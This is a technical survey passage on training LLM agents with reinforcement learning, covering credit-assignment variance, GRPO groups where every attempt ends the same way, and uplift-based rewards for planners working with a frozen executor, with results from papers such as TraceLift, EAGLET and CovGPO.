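An update changes all the decisions in a rollout at once, so their noise accumulates. Write $u_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the direction in weight space that makes decision $t$ more likely. With broadcast credit and a baseline $b$, one rollout contributes $(R-b)\sum_t u_t$ to the gradient estimate. The directions from different turns are uncorrelated, because each averages zero in its own state. If the task succeeds half the time and $b = 0.5$, then $(R-b)^2$ is always 1/4, and the expected squared length of the contribution is

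$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\Big\|^2 = \frac14 \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|u_t\|^2.$$

If $\|u_t\|^2$ averages $c$ at every turn, this comes to $cT/4$, and nearly all of it is noise. Doubling the number of turns doubles the variance. Multiplying each $u_t$ by its own true advantage $A(s_t,a_t)$ would avoid this growth. The squared advantages sum to at most 1/4 on average, so the noise would stay near or below $c/4$ however long the rollout.

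*Drowning in Routine* shows that the strength of the signal depends on the kind of turn as well as the number of turns. It defines a turn as routine if every option leads to the same distribution of outcomes, and as critical otherwise. For a coding agent, deciding which file to patch is usually critical, while choosing between two equivalent ways of running the tests is routine. Adding routine turns leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but with broadcast credit each one adds noise. If the number of critical turns stays fixed, the signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. It falls much less in a long task where most turns are critical.

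The paper tests this in an artificial game where an agent must find the right doors, with an adjustable number of inconsequential steps between them. Exact advantages gave a signal-to-noise ratio 2.3 times that of shared credit when every turn was critical, and 17.4 times when only one turn in 51 was. The effect on learning speed was much smaller. The two methods needed about the same number of training steps in the first case, and shared credit needed about twice as many in the second. Even this comparison favors exact advantages, because that method ran extra rollouts from every visited state to estimate that state's value. The experiments used a small transformer, and nobody knows what share of turns is critical in real agent tasks.

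A fixed baseline can increase the noise. In the library example, a rollout in which the executor returned the wrong name has a 0.1 chance of success. Subtracting the task average of 0.5 from its reward gives an average squared credit of 0.25, compared with 0.10 when nothing is subtracted and 0.09 when the correct state value is subtracted. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn about this case in *From Outcomes to Actions*. In a search task, they estimated state values by grouping states with identical search results, and found that the gap between these values and the starting value could become much larger as they allowed more turns.

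Jiang and colleagues also report that GRPO trained stably over short interactions but became unstable over longer ones, often with a sudden collapse in reward. They plausibly attribute this to noisy gradients, made worse by rare and meaningless tokens that become more common after tool feedback and have very large $u_t$. When the reward is 0 or 1, the variance of the final return for a given action never exceeds 1/4, so it cannot grow exponentially with the number of turns, as they write that it can. Instead, the number of decisions that receive the noisy reward grows.

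Correct state values would remove only part of the noise. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ from the final reward takes out the effect of everything before turn $t$, but leaves the effect of everything after it. If all the terms in the decomposition were equally large, this would roughly halve the variance. It would still grow with the number of turns. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for conversation, reaches a compatible result for PPO and GRPO. Under its assumptions, the variance of both increases with the number of dialogue turns, and so does the absolute gap between them, but the ratio need not widen. (Learned estimates of state values bring errors of their own, which a later section covers.)

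### A controlled test with a single final reward

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, measured how well several training methods work as sequences get longer when the only reward comes at the end. A small transformer had to reverse a sequence of binary tokens and received a reward only if the entire output was correct. There was no executor, so the reward depended only on the model's own tokens.

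Like GRPO, Kaddour's method, TPO, samples a group of outputs, but it then calculates how much probability each output in the group should have and trains the model to match those targets. With one success among eight equally likely outputs, the success's target is about 75% of the group's probability. Once the model matches the targets, the update no longer changes it.

The table gives the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake after training. GRPO and TPO sampled eight outputs per prompt, and PPO sampled one. This version of PPO did not use a second network to estimate state values.

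| Method | Length 7 | Length 8 | Length 9 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| GRPO | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| GRPO without the drift penalty | 66.6 | 92.5 | over 95 | over 95 |
| PPO | 12.0 | 26.3 | 90.6 | over 95 |

GRPO's error more than tripled between lengths 7 and 10. This version of GRPO penalizes the model for drifting from the one that produced the current batch, mainly to keep several passes over the same few successes from moving the weights too far. Without this penalty, it performed very badly even at length 7. PPO still had high errors when given as many total outputs as GRPO: 38.6%, 62.1%, 66.2% and over 95%.

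Kaddour concludes that the bottleneck with terminal rewards is extracting useful signal from sparse outcomes, not gradient variance. The reversal task provides good evidence for this. TPO and GRPO used the same number of outputs and scored each output as a whole, without assigning credit to individual tokens. A control that kept TPO's sampling and scores but used an ordinary policy-gradient update had an error above 99% at length 10. The rewards contained enough information to learn the task, but the other methods made poor use of it.

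But the test doesn't rule out variance as a cause. In another experiment at length 8, GRPO's error fell from 19.4% with groups of four to 4.4% with groups of 32. Larger groups average out noise, but they are also more likely to contain a success, so the improvement fits both explanations. GRPO was also very sensitive to its settings. With groups of 32, its error fell from 37.6% with two passes over each batch to 1.1% with 16. Some of its disadvantage in the table may therefore come from its settings.

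The reversal task also favours Kaddour's conclusion because, unlike in most agent tasks, success requires every token to be correct. A random guess at length 10 succeeds only once in 1,024 attempts, but that success shows that all ten choices were correct. In the 20-turn example, half of all rollouts succeed, but many of these contain the worse instruction and owe their success to luck on other turns. Successes there are hard to interpret, and variance is the main obstacle. Kaddour's explanation fits the early stages of training on hard tasks much better than later stages, when the model succeeds fairly often.

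In this experiment, each additional token adds a decision and halves the chance that a random guess succeeds, so the rising errors reflect both the number of decisions and the rarity of success. On language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, TPO and GRPO finished with similar accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a graph-colouring puzzle, however, one model learned almost nothing with GRPO and scored about 0.96 with TPO.

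### When final outcomes are enough in theory

Better algorithms can help only if the outcomes contain enough information. Theorists have therefore studied how many more rollouts any method would need if it saw only final outcomes than if it saw a reward after every step. The important distinction is whether the number of rollouts grows polynomially or exponentially with the number of steps, $T$. If it grows as $T^3$, doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight, but if it grows as $2^T$, every additional step doubles it.

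Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the extra cost can be polynomial. They consider a fixed collection of rollouts in which the learner sees only each rollout's total reward. Their method finds the step rewards that best explain those totals, then passes them to an ordinary learning algorithm. The number of rollouts needed to keep the error from this substitution below $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as

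$$n \sim \frac{C\,T^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which a policy under evaluation visits some combination of state and decision more often than the policy that collected the data.

Totals are enough to estimate step rewards when many routes pass through the same state, because the data then contain different combinations of first and second halves. A learner might give too much credit to the first half of a rollout and too little to the second half and still get the total right, but these errors would show up in the totals of other combinations.

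*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a learner that collects its own data. Such a learner can also succeed with a polynomial number of attempts, again if a suitable measure of coverage is small. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) makes the result for fixed data more precise by showing that seeing only totals adds one factor of $T$, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can avoid it.

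These results are much less reassuring for a planner whose state is its whole transcript. Two rollouts that find the architect's name in different ways have different transcripts, so they never pass through the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when the state contains the full history, as it does when a language model adds tokens to its context, $C$ essentially measures coverage of whole rollouts. If the data come from a planner that chooses evenly between two instructions at each of 20 turns, any particular sequence of instructions appears about once in a million rollouts. A language model may well treat similar transcripts alike, but the theorem does not guarantee that this will help.

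Another mismatch is that the theory compares a total with the step rewards that add up to it, while in the basic agent task every reward before the last is zero. Revealing the step rewards would therefore add no information. The planner needs to know its advantages, which are not part of the reward. Jia and colleagues show that the advantages of any fixed policy would make good step rewards, because maximising their sum leads to the same best policy as maximising the original reward. They also prove that $Q$ values can fail as step rewards.

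The number of rollouts needed can grow exponentially when success requires every step to be right. Suppose each of $T$ steps has one correct option out of two, and the data come from random choices. Every correct option appears in half of the rollouts, so coverage looks excellent, but only one rollout in $2^T$ succeeds and all the failures receive the same reward. If every step were labeled as correct or incorrect, a few rollouts would be enough to find the solution. Ren and Xie prove that any method may need on the order of $2^T$ rollouts for objectives of this kind, even in a deterministic environment. Choosing new attempts based on earlier results does not remove this exponential requirement. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that methods that can only check complete outputs may also need on the order of $2^T$ checks.

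Learning from only a total reward can take exponentially many attempts even when there are few steps. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough if the learner sees a reward after each step, but the number grows exponentially in $d$ if it sees only the total. The difficulty in this problem comes from the complicated form of the reward, so limiting the number of turns would not solve it.

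Later steps can also weaken the effects of earlier ones. Emadi (2026) proves in *The Critical Horizon* that if every step shrinks the difference between good and bad states by at least a fixed proportion, the number of outcomes needed to judge an early step grows exponentially with the number of steps after it. Suppose a rollout is either on track or off track and has a 5% chance of switching at each turn. If the first decision determines which state it starts in, that decision changes the probability of being on track by 100 percentage points at first, but by only 12 points after 20 more turns. Each additional turn raises the number of rollouts needed to detect the effect by about 23%.

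The harm from this loss is limited because the blurring also makes the early decision matter less. A choice that changes the success rate by one point is very hard to judge, but choosing wrongly lowers that rate by only one point. The harm becomes serious when a task contains many such choices and the trained model chooses wrongly in a large share of them.

Exponential lower bounds describe the worst case, but a trained language model rarely starts from random guesses. If a 20-turn task requires every decision to be right and the planner gets each one right with probability 0.97, it already succeeds 54% of the time. At 0.80 per decision the success rate is about 1%, and at 0.50 it is about one in a million.

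## Groups in which every attempt ends the same way

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If all eight rollouts of a task fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The update then multiplies every token's gradient by zero, however good or bad the individual decisions were. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) describes the same problem for groups of several attempts at one step of a task.

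If each of $G$ rollouts succeeds independently with probability $p$, all of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The probability of a uniform-outcome group is therefore

$$P(\text{uniform}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 52% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
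| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A success rate of 98% gives the same figures as 2%, because the formula is symmetric in success and failure. With AgentFlow's batches of 32 questions and eight rollouts each, a 2% success rate would leave only about five questions per batch with any signal.

Increasing the group size helps only gradually when success is rare. At a 2% success rate, doubling the group from 8 to 16 rollouts lowers the share of uniform groups only from 85% to 72%. Two separate groups of eight would be just as likely to produce at least one mixed group, since either way at least one of the 16 rollouts has to succeed. Bay and Yearick calculate that, at a 5% success rate, a group needs 69 rollouts before its average update reaches 95% of the size it would have with unlimited rollouts, compared with 11 at a 50% success rate.

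Real training can lose much of its data to uniform groups. Bay and Yearick report that 44% of groups on Big-Math were uniform with eight rollouts per problem. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports 85% at the worst point of training. It also derives the success rate below which most groups are uniform, about 8% for groups of eight.

### What freezing the executor changes

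When the model being trained is also the one that acts, it may later succeed at a task it once always failed, because practice on other tasks improves its general skills. A frozen executor never improves, so tasks that it always fails or always completes, whatever guidance it receives, provide no learning signal throughout training.

Few tasks are impossible in this strict sense just because the executor fails them alone, since a planner can break a task into easier steps or even write part of the answer itself. But if the library's records are missing from the executor's search engine and the planner does not know the birth year, no instruction will help.

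The average success rate doesn't show how common these tasks are. Suppose the executor always fails 30 of 100 tasks, always completes another 30, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 40, where the planner's instructions matter. At least 60% of groups are then uniform. The overall success rate is 50%, and if every task had that rate, the formula would predict almost no uniform groups. In a job with 32,000 executor calls, like the one Asawa and colleagues priced, about 19,200 calls would produce no reward signal.

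Because the executor does not change, a developer could test the tasks once and remove the hopeless ones before training, but hopeless tasks are hard to identify. Eight attempts at a task with a 10% success rate will all fail 43% of the time. Even hundreds of failures show only that the untrained planner's instructions do not work, and the executor might still succeed with better ones.

### Sampling until the outcomes are mixed

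*DAPO* (2025), a training method for mathematical reasoning, discards uniform groups and samples more questions until mixed groups fill the batch. A 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50% when this step, called dynamic sampling, was added as the last of several changes to GRPO. The share of questions that the model answered correctly on every attempt kept growing during training, so without resampling, fewer and fewer questions would have contributed.

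Resampling can take many rollouts. If every task had a 2% success rate, getting one usable group would mean sampling an average of 6.7 groups, or about 54 rollouts. In the example with 60 silent tasks out of 100, it would take at least 20 rollouts. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because generation time depends mainly on the few longest answers, but it still adds to the bill of a developer who pays for every call to a frozen executor.

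Plain GRPO already favours tasks of medium difficulty because uniform groups contribute nothing to the update, leaving aside penalties that do not depend on the reward. With eight rollouts, 99% of groups have mixed outcomes at a 50% success rate but only 15% at 2%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) attributes this bias to discarding uniform groups, but discarding and resampling them only leaves the bias uncorrected, while keeping the average direction of the update and making it less noisy. *Reinforce-Ada* instead gives harder tasks more rollouts, which with a frozen executor could mean giving the most rollouts to tasks the executor can never do.

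Resampling does not always help, either. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), dynamic sampling held back further improvement after accuracy peaked around step 75, and it used substantially more compute. The paper suggests that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a question and leave only poor ones. That explanation does not fit the method in *DAPO*, which keeps any group that contains both correct and incorrect answers.

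### Finding differences among failures

Resampling throws away rollouts that may contain useful information. One rollout might have found the right room and object before running out of time, while another repeated the same useless action. A denser reward, which a later section covers, could distinguish them. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another approach, RL-ZVP, which bases credit on how uncertain the model was about each token.

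Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, use the observations that each rollout encountered. Their method, CovGPO, calculates first-visit coverage, the share of steps that led to an observation the rollout had not seen before:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \mathbf{1}\big[o_{i,t+1} \notin \{o_{i,1},\dots,o_{i,t}\}\big].$$

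Here $o_{i,t}$ is the observation before step $t$ of rollout $i$, and the bracket counts as 1 when the next observation is new. If every rollout in the group has a reward of zero and their coverage differs, the advantage becomes

$$\hat A_i = \lambda\,\frac{P_i - \bar P}{\sigma_P},$$

where $\bar P$ and $\sigma_P$ are the mean and standard deviation of coverage in the group. The scale $\lambda$ is at most 0.3 and shrinks as fewer groups fail completely. Every other group keeps its usual advantage.

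Suppose an agent has to put a cool tomato on the countertop, and four rollouts of ten steps all fail. One makes good progress and has eight new observations. Another explores less and has five. A third shuttles between two rooms, so its observation changes nine times but is new only twice. The last mostly repeats actions that do nothing and has one new observation. Before scaling by $\lambda$, their advantages are $+1.46$, $+0.37$, $-0.73$ and $-1.10$.

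Yang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with up to 50 steps, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site with up to 15 steps. The trained models acted directly, without a frozen executor. The researchers added coverage to GRPO and to two methods that make finer comparisons, GiGPO and HGPO. GiGPO also compares steps that start from the same state, and HGPO also takes the histories of those steps into account. The table shows success rates in percent before and after adding coverage, mostly averaged over three training runs.

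| Base method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 → 74.5 | 56.8 → 60.9 | 77.6 → 79.7 | 66.1 → 68.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 → 92.2 | 65.0 → 72.4 | 90.8 → 92.5 | 72.8 → 76.2 |
| HGPO | 92.8 → 95.7 | 71.5 → 75.7 | 95.4 → 95.7 | 78.5 → 79.7 |

Every average rose, but the gains for plain GRPO, which uses broadcast credit, were small compared with the variation between runs. On ALFWorld with the smaller model, GRPO gained 1.7 points, and its results had a standard deviation of 3.6. A multi-turn version of DAPO reached 84.9% in the same setting, compared with 74.5% for GRPO with coverage. But DAPO needed many more rollouts, and Yang and colleagues report a generation overhead of 10.5 hours for the smaller model and 43.6 hours for the larger one. Coverage reuses existing rollouts and adds almost no overhead.

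Ablations on ALFWorld with GiGPO and the smaller model show that the content of the signal matters. GiGPO alone reached 86.7% success. Using random scores instead of coverage lowered this to 77.3%, and shuffling the coverage scores among rollouts lowered it to 74.2%. Rewarding low coverage gave 22.7% in a single run. Crediting every change of observation, including returns to old ones, gave 88.9%, compared with 92.2% for crediting only first visits. In a separate test with GRPO, coverage was applied to all groups, including those with successes, and success fell to 68.3%, below GRPO alone.

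The method is also sensitive to the cap on $\lambda$. Success was 92.2% with a cap of 0.3, 78.3% at 0.5, 83.6% at 0.7 and 91.4% at 1.0. Caps of 0.5 and 0.7 did worse than no coverage, and nothing in the method explains why 0.5 should do worse than 1.0. The results at neighbouring settings do not support Yang and colleagues' description of 0.3 as a robust default.

### When coverage rewards the wrong thing

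A rollout can have high coverage without being close to success, as when an agent visits every room while carrying the wrong object. To test the connection, Yang and colleagues took 246 pairs of failed rollouts, each pair from the same group, and let both rollouts continue for 25 more steps. The higher-coverage rollout then succeeded in 11 pairs (4.47%) and the lower-coverage one in 8 (3.25%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

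A policy that maximised coverage would keep visiting new places and never finish the task. CovGPO limits this risk by using coverage only when every rollout has failed. In one training run, the share of comparisons that used coverage fell from 29.4% to 4.7%.

Giving every decision in a rollout the same credit for the rollout's coverage can also reward the wrong decision. Suppose an agent has two moves, can go forward or stay put on each, and succeeds only by going forward twice. Among the failures, going forward and then staying has above-average coverage, so both decisions receive positive credit, including the decision to stop just short of the goal. An all-failed group cannot include a rollout that went forward at that point for comparison, because that rollout would have succeeded. Yang and colleagues prove that the coverage update in this example makes the final forward move less likely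 on average.

A frozen executor would create two further problems for CovGPO. CovGPO counts an observation as new unless its text exactly matches an earlier one, so an executor that words its replies differently each time could make repeated requests look like exploration. The more serious problem is tasks that the executor can never do. Every attempt in their groups fails, so coverage would keep pushing the planner to explore even though no exploration could lead to success.

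### Falling reward variance and training collapse

Jiang and colleagues saw training collapse suddenly over long interactions. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the spread of rewards within groups sometimes fell well before this happened. The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on simple games. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the standard deviation of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, and average reward collapsed at step 90. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the two fell together near step 10, so there was no warning. The models' reasoning also became repetitive, a pattern the researchers call the "Echo Trap".

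A drop in reward variance can warn of trouble in training, but it also occurs when a model masters its tasks. In Frozen Lake, performance was near its best when the variance dropped. Training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards still helped. With PPO in Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of tasks extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping the top 50% prevented collapse. This filtering helped GRPO only modestly.

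*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why removing uniform groups can prevent a collapse as well as save effort. Many training methods include a penalty for drifting from a reference model and a bonus for varied output, and neither depends on the reward. When all rewards in a group are equal, these terms still change the weights, with no task signal to oppose them. The researchers found that the model's reasoning could then drift towards generic text that looked varied but had little to do with the task. In a test on Sokoban, they trained separate models on four quarters of the tasks, ranked by reward variance. Success was 21.1% and 19.5% for the two higher-variance quarters, and 10.7% and 11.0% for the two lower-variance ones.

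Collapse can have other causes. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces it to models confusing the special tokens that mark tool calls. This ruins the format of their output but leaves their underlying ability intact. Training first on correct examples stabilised one model, but another still collapsed occasionally. *T²PO* (2026) reports that recent methods for training agents remain unstable and that their results vary with the random seed.

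Filtering by reward variance also has limits. In *RAGEN-2*, it raised GRPO's best success rate by an average of 3.7 points across four tasks but lowered it by 3.0 points in Frozen Lake. When the researchers made that game more random, the filter's advantage with PPO disappeared at the highest noise levels, because rewards then varied mostly by chance. An unreliable frozen executor could have the same effect, because a group may then contain both successes and failures even when the planner's decisions made no difference.

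## Separating the trained model's effect from the frozen model's

A frozen executor can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next when given the same task and the same advice, because it samples its words at random and its tools may return different results. This executor noise changes the trained component's reward, which is a problem even if the trained component makes only one decision per task.

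### How much of the reward depends on the advice

Suppose an advisor writes one piece of advice $a$ before the executor starts, and let $q(a)$ be the executor's probability of success with that advice. For a given task, the law of total variance splits the variance of the reward into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q(a))}_{\text{advice}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[q(a)(1-q(a))\big]}_{\text{executor noise}}.$$

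This is the single-decision case of the earlier split between a planner's advantages and the surprises that follow them.

For example, suppose the executor succeeds 70% of the time with good advice and 50% of the time with bad advice, and the advisor gives each half the time. The overall success rate is 60%, so the variance of the reward is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The two success rates are each 0.1 from the average, so the advice accounts for only $0.1^2 = 0.01$ of this 0.24, or about 4%, even though good advice raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. The other 0.23 is executor noise.

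A developer can reduce the noise by running the executor several times with the same advice and averaging the rewards. With $m$ runs, the executor noise falls to $0.23/m$ while the advice still contributes 0.01. Four runs raise the advice's share to $0.01/0.0675$, or about 15%.

### When repeated runs are worth their cost

Four runs per piece of advice also cost four times as much. With a fixed budget of $N$ executor runs, the developer can test only $N/m$ pieces of advice. If $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance due to advice and $\sigma_E^2$ the executor noise, the average reward over all $N$ runs has variance

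$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2/m}{N/m} = \frac{m\,\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}{N}.$$

This variance is smallest when $m = 1$. With 32 runs, it is 0.0075 if we test 32 pieces of advice once each and 0.0084 if we test eight pieces four times each. The policy gradient is also an average over pieces of advice, so with a fixed baseline and the same total number of executor runs, repeating runs of the same advice cannot make it less noisy.

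When training their advisors, Asawa and colleagues considered averaging several runs per piece of advice. They expected this to make training more stable but decided against it because it would have multiplied their executor calls. The formula suggests that they lost little, since extra runs are better used to test new advice.

Running the executor more than once on the same advice can help when producing the advice uses a lot of the budget. If one piece of advice uses as much of the budget as $c$ executor runs, the best number of runs per piece for a plain average is about $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_E^2/\sigma_A^2}$, and never less than one. In the example, this is about five when $c = 1$. For a small advisor working with an expensive commercial model, $c$ is close to zero and one run is best.

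Repeated executor runs can also help when the developer uses each score individually, for instance to pick the best advice. With one run each, the good advice beats the bad advice 35% of the time, loses 15% of the time and ties otherwise, so breaking ties with a coin toss picks the good advice 60% of the time. With four runs each, this rises to 71%. Repeats also matter when normalising scores, because executor noise inflates the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In the example, averaging four runs reduces the standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.26, which nearly doubles the credit for the same real difference in advice quality.

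*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) directly measures what happens when a developer picks winners from single runs. Koyluoglu ran a frozen executor once with each of several fixed strategies and recorded the best result for every task. On BIRD, a benchmark of database-query questions, choosing the best of nine strategies for each question appeared to raise accuracy by 20.1 points. When Koyluoglu ran the winning strategies again, the gain was only 11.3 points. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the gain fell from 9.6 to 6.5 points. Luck accounted for nearly half of the apparent gain on BIRD and about a third on WebShop.

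### What uplift adds to a reward

An executor that succeeds 90% of the time without help will make almost any harmless advice look good. Uplift corrects for this by subtracting the success rate without advice, $q_0$, from the success rate with it:

$$u(a) = q(a) - q_0.$$

Subtracting $q_0$ makes no difference within a GRPO group. All the advice in a group concerns the same task, so $q_0$ is constant and cancels when the training code subtracts the group mean. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for its own reward. Measuring $q_0$ separately for each piece of advice would only add noise. An uplift reward can therefore change what GRPO learns only if it processes the uplift further, such as by multiplying it by another score or comparing it with a threshold.

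### TraceLift: uplift multiplied by quality

TraceLift, the method of Han and colleagues, trains a planner to write a reasoning trace, which a frozen executor turns into a program or a final answer. Some traces are correct but unhelpful. In one coding task, an untrained planner gave the correct recursive definition of the Fibonacci sequence, but this leads to a program too slow for the tests. The planner trained with TraceLift described a loop that keeps the last two values and updates them.

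The reward combines the outcome $R$ of a run with a quality score $g(a)$ between 0 and 1 and an estimate of uplift, $\hat u(a)$:

$$\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12\, g(a)\,\hat u(a).$$

The training code estimates uplift by running the executor three times with the trace and three times without it, using the same sampling settings. The quality score comes from a separate reward model, which Han and colleagues trained on 6,000 groups of traces. Each group has one good trace and several copies with deliberate errors, such as a missing edge case or a wrong operation. On held-out mathematics problems, the reward model ranked the good trace above a flawed one 99% of the time.

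The table shows average accuracy in percent for an untrained planner, one trained on outcomes alone, and one trained with TraceLift. In each row, the planner and executor come from the same model family.

| Model | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5 → 52.3 → 54.9 | 46.5 → 64.7 → 69.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.8 → 32.5 → 34.5 | 12.7 → 22.1 → 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.7 → 65.9 → 68.3 | 71.2 → 71.5 → 72.3 |

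TraceLift beat outcome-only training in all six comparisons, and not simply by producing longer traces. Late in training on code, its traces averaged 136 tokens, compared with 166 for outcome-only training.

Changing parts of the reward on the Qwen2.5-7B code tasks gave these averages:

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 52.3 |
| Outcome plus quality, without uplift | 51.5 |
| Quality times uplift, without outcome | 52.7 |
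| Full reward, with an untrained judge for quality | 51.5 |
| Full TraceLift reward | 54.9 |

The untrained judge, a general language model with the same scoring instructions, gave 95.5% of 600 logged traces a perfect score. When the quality score is constant, the expected reward ranks traces exactly as outcomes do, but it averages over more executor runs. If those runs are independent, training with this judge has roughly half the executor noise of outcome-only training. It still did slightly worse, so less executor noise brought no visible benefit in this test.

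Accuracy was 53.7% when uplift was estimated from one run, 54.9% with three and 53.2% with five. Variation between training runs is a more likely explanation than the one Han and colleagues suggest, which is that too much averaging cancels small positive and negative effects. More runs leave the expected reward unchanged and only bring the estimate closer to it, and the gap between three and five runs is 21 of 1,228 test problems. The gap between TraceLift and outcome-only training on these tasks is not much larger, at 32 problems, so the consistency across models is better evidence for the method than any single result.

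The theoretical analysis in the paper assumes a fixed executor and prompt, matched sampling settings, a checker that returns 0 or 1, and a fixed quality model. Under these assumptions, the expected reward is

$$\tfrac12 q_0 + \tfrac12\big(1 + g(a)\big)\,u(a).$$

A trace with no uplift gains nothing from a high quality score, and a harmful trace is penalised more if its quality score is high. But TraceLift no longer maximises the success rate, because a higher quality score can outweigh a smaller uplift. A trace with an uplift of 0.30 and a quality score of 0.2 gets $1.2 \times 0.30 = 0.36$, while one with an uplift of 0.25 and a quality score of 0.9 gets $1.9 \times 0.25 = 0.475$. On tasks that the executor always solves alone, uplift can never be positive, so among equally harmful traces the reward is higher for those with lower quality scores.

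The analysis covers only the randomised executor that Han and colleagues used in training. In evaluation, the executor always picked its most likely next token, so only the experiments show that the benefit carries over to evaluation.

### Plans that have to improve on an unaided attempt

*A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner called EAGLET that writes one plan before the executor starts a long task. The researchers were concerned that a poor plan would receive a high reward if a capable executor succeeded despite it. Their executor capability gain reward therefore uses two frozen versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one without task-specific training and one trained on the tasks. Each version attempts the task with and without the plan.

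For each executor, the plan earns nothing unless it raises the completion score $r$. If it does, the reward depends on the number of steps taken with the plan, $n_1$, and without it, $n_0$:

$$\mathbf{1}\big[r_{\text{plan}} > r_{\text{no plan}}\big]\,(1+\alpha)^{\,n_0 - n_1}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

The training code adds up the rewards from the two executors, plus a point for correct formatting. Because of the factor for steps, a plan that leads to success in 10 steps earns about six times as much as one that takes 20.

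When tasks either succeed or fail, the comparison differs from uplift. Leaving aside the factor for steps, a plan gets a reward of 1 when the attempt with it succeeds and the attempt without it fails, which happens with probability $q(a)(1-q_0)$ if the attempts are independent. For any one task, this probability ranks plans in the same order as their success rates, but tasks that the executor usually completes alone get less weight. If the executor always completes a task alone, no plan for it can get a reward, even one that would save many steps.

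The table shows how the choice of reward affected results on ALFWorld's household tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the executor in evaluation. Without a plan, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 75.5% of tasks.

| Training of the planner | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of written plans only | 79.6 |
| Reward for completion, weaker executor | 81.5 |
| Reward for gain, weaker executor | 82.7 |
| Reward for gain, stronger executor | 80.0 |
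| Reward for gain, both executors | 84.0 |

With the same weaker executor, rewarding gain instead of completion added 1.2 points, or about three of the 274 tasks. The choice of executor mattered more. Training with only the stronger executor barely improved on imitation, probably because that executor already completed most tasks unaided and so rarely produced a reward. Removing the step factor lowered success to 83.2% and lengthened GPT-4.1's attempts by about one step.

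EAGLET's plans raised GPT-4.1's average score across ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld (a set of simulated science experiments) from 75.5 to 82.2, and GPT-5's from 84.5 to 88.1. The reinforcement learning used neither model, so the plans also helped executors other than those that had produced the reward.

### Testing a skill with a second attempt

SkillMentor, by Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026), trains a 4-billion-parameter "Mentor" to find a frozen executor's weaknesses and write skills that correct them. The Mentor explores an environment and proposes eight tasks. The executor and a stronger reference model attempt each one, and a judge model scores both attempts between 0 and 1. The Mentor's reward for a task is the amount by which the reference model outscores the executor.

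If the largest gap is big enough, the Mentor writes eight candidate skills for that task. The executor tries the task again with each of them, and the candidate earns

$$0.3 f + 0.7\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}),$$

where $f$ is 1 for correct formatting and $s_{\text{old}}$ is the executor's score on its original attempt. The best candidate enters the skill library if it raises the score by more than 0.5.

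Bao and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and computer apps, and on BFCLv3, a benchmark for calling software functions.

| Executor | AppWorld accuracy (%) | BFCLv3 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.0 → 41.0 | 47.8 → 68.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.4 → 35.1 | 40.2 → 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20.8 → 30.5 | 35.5 → 52.3 |

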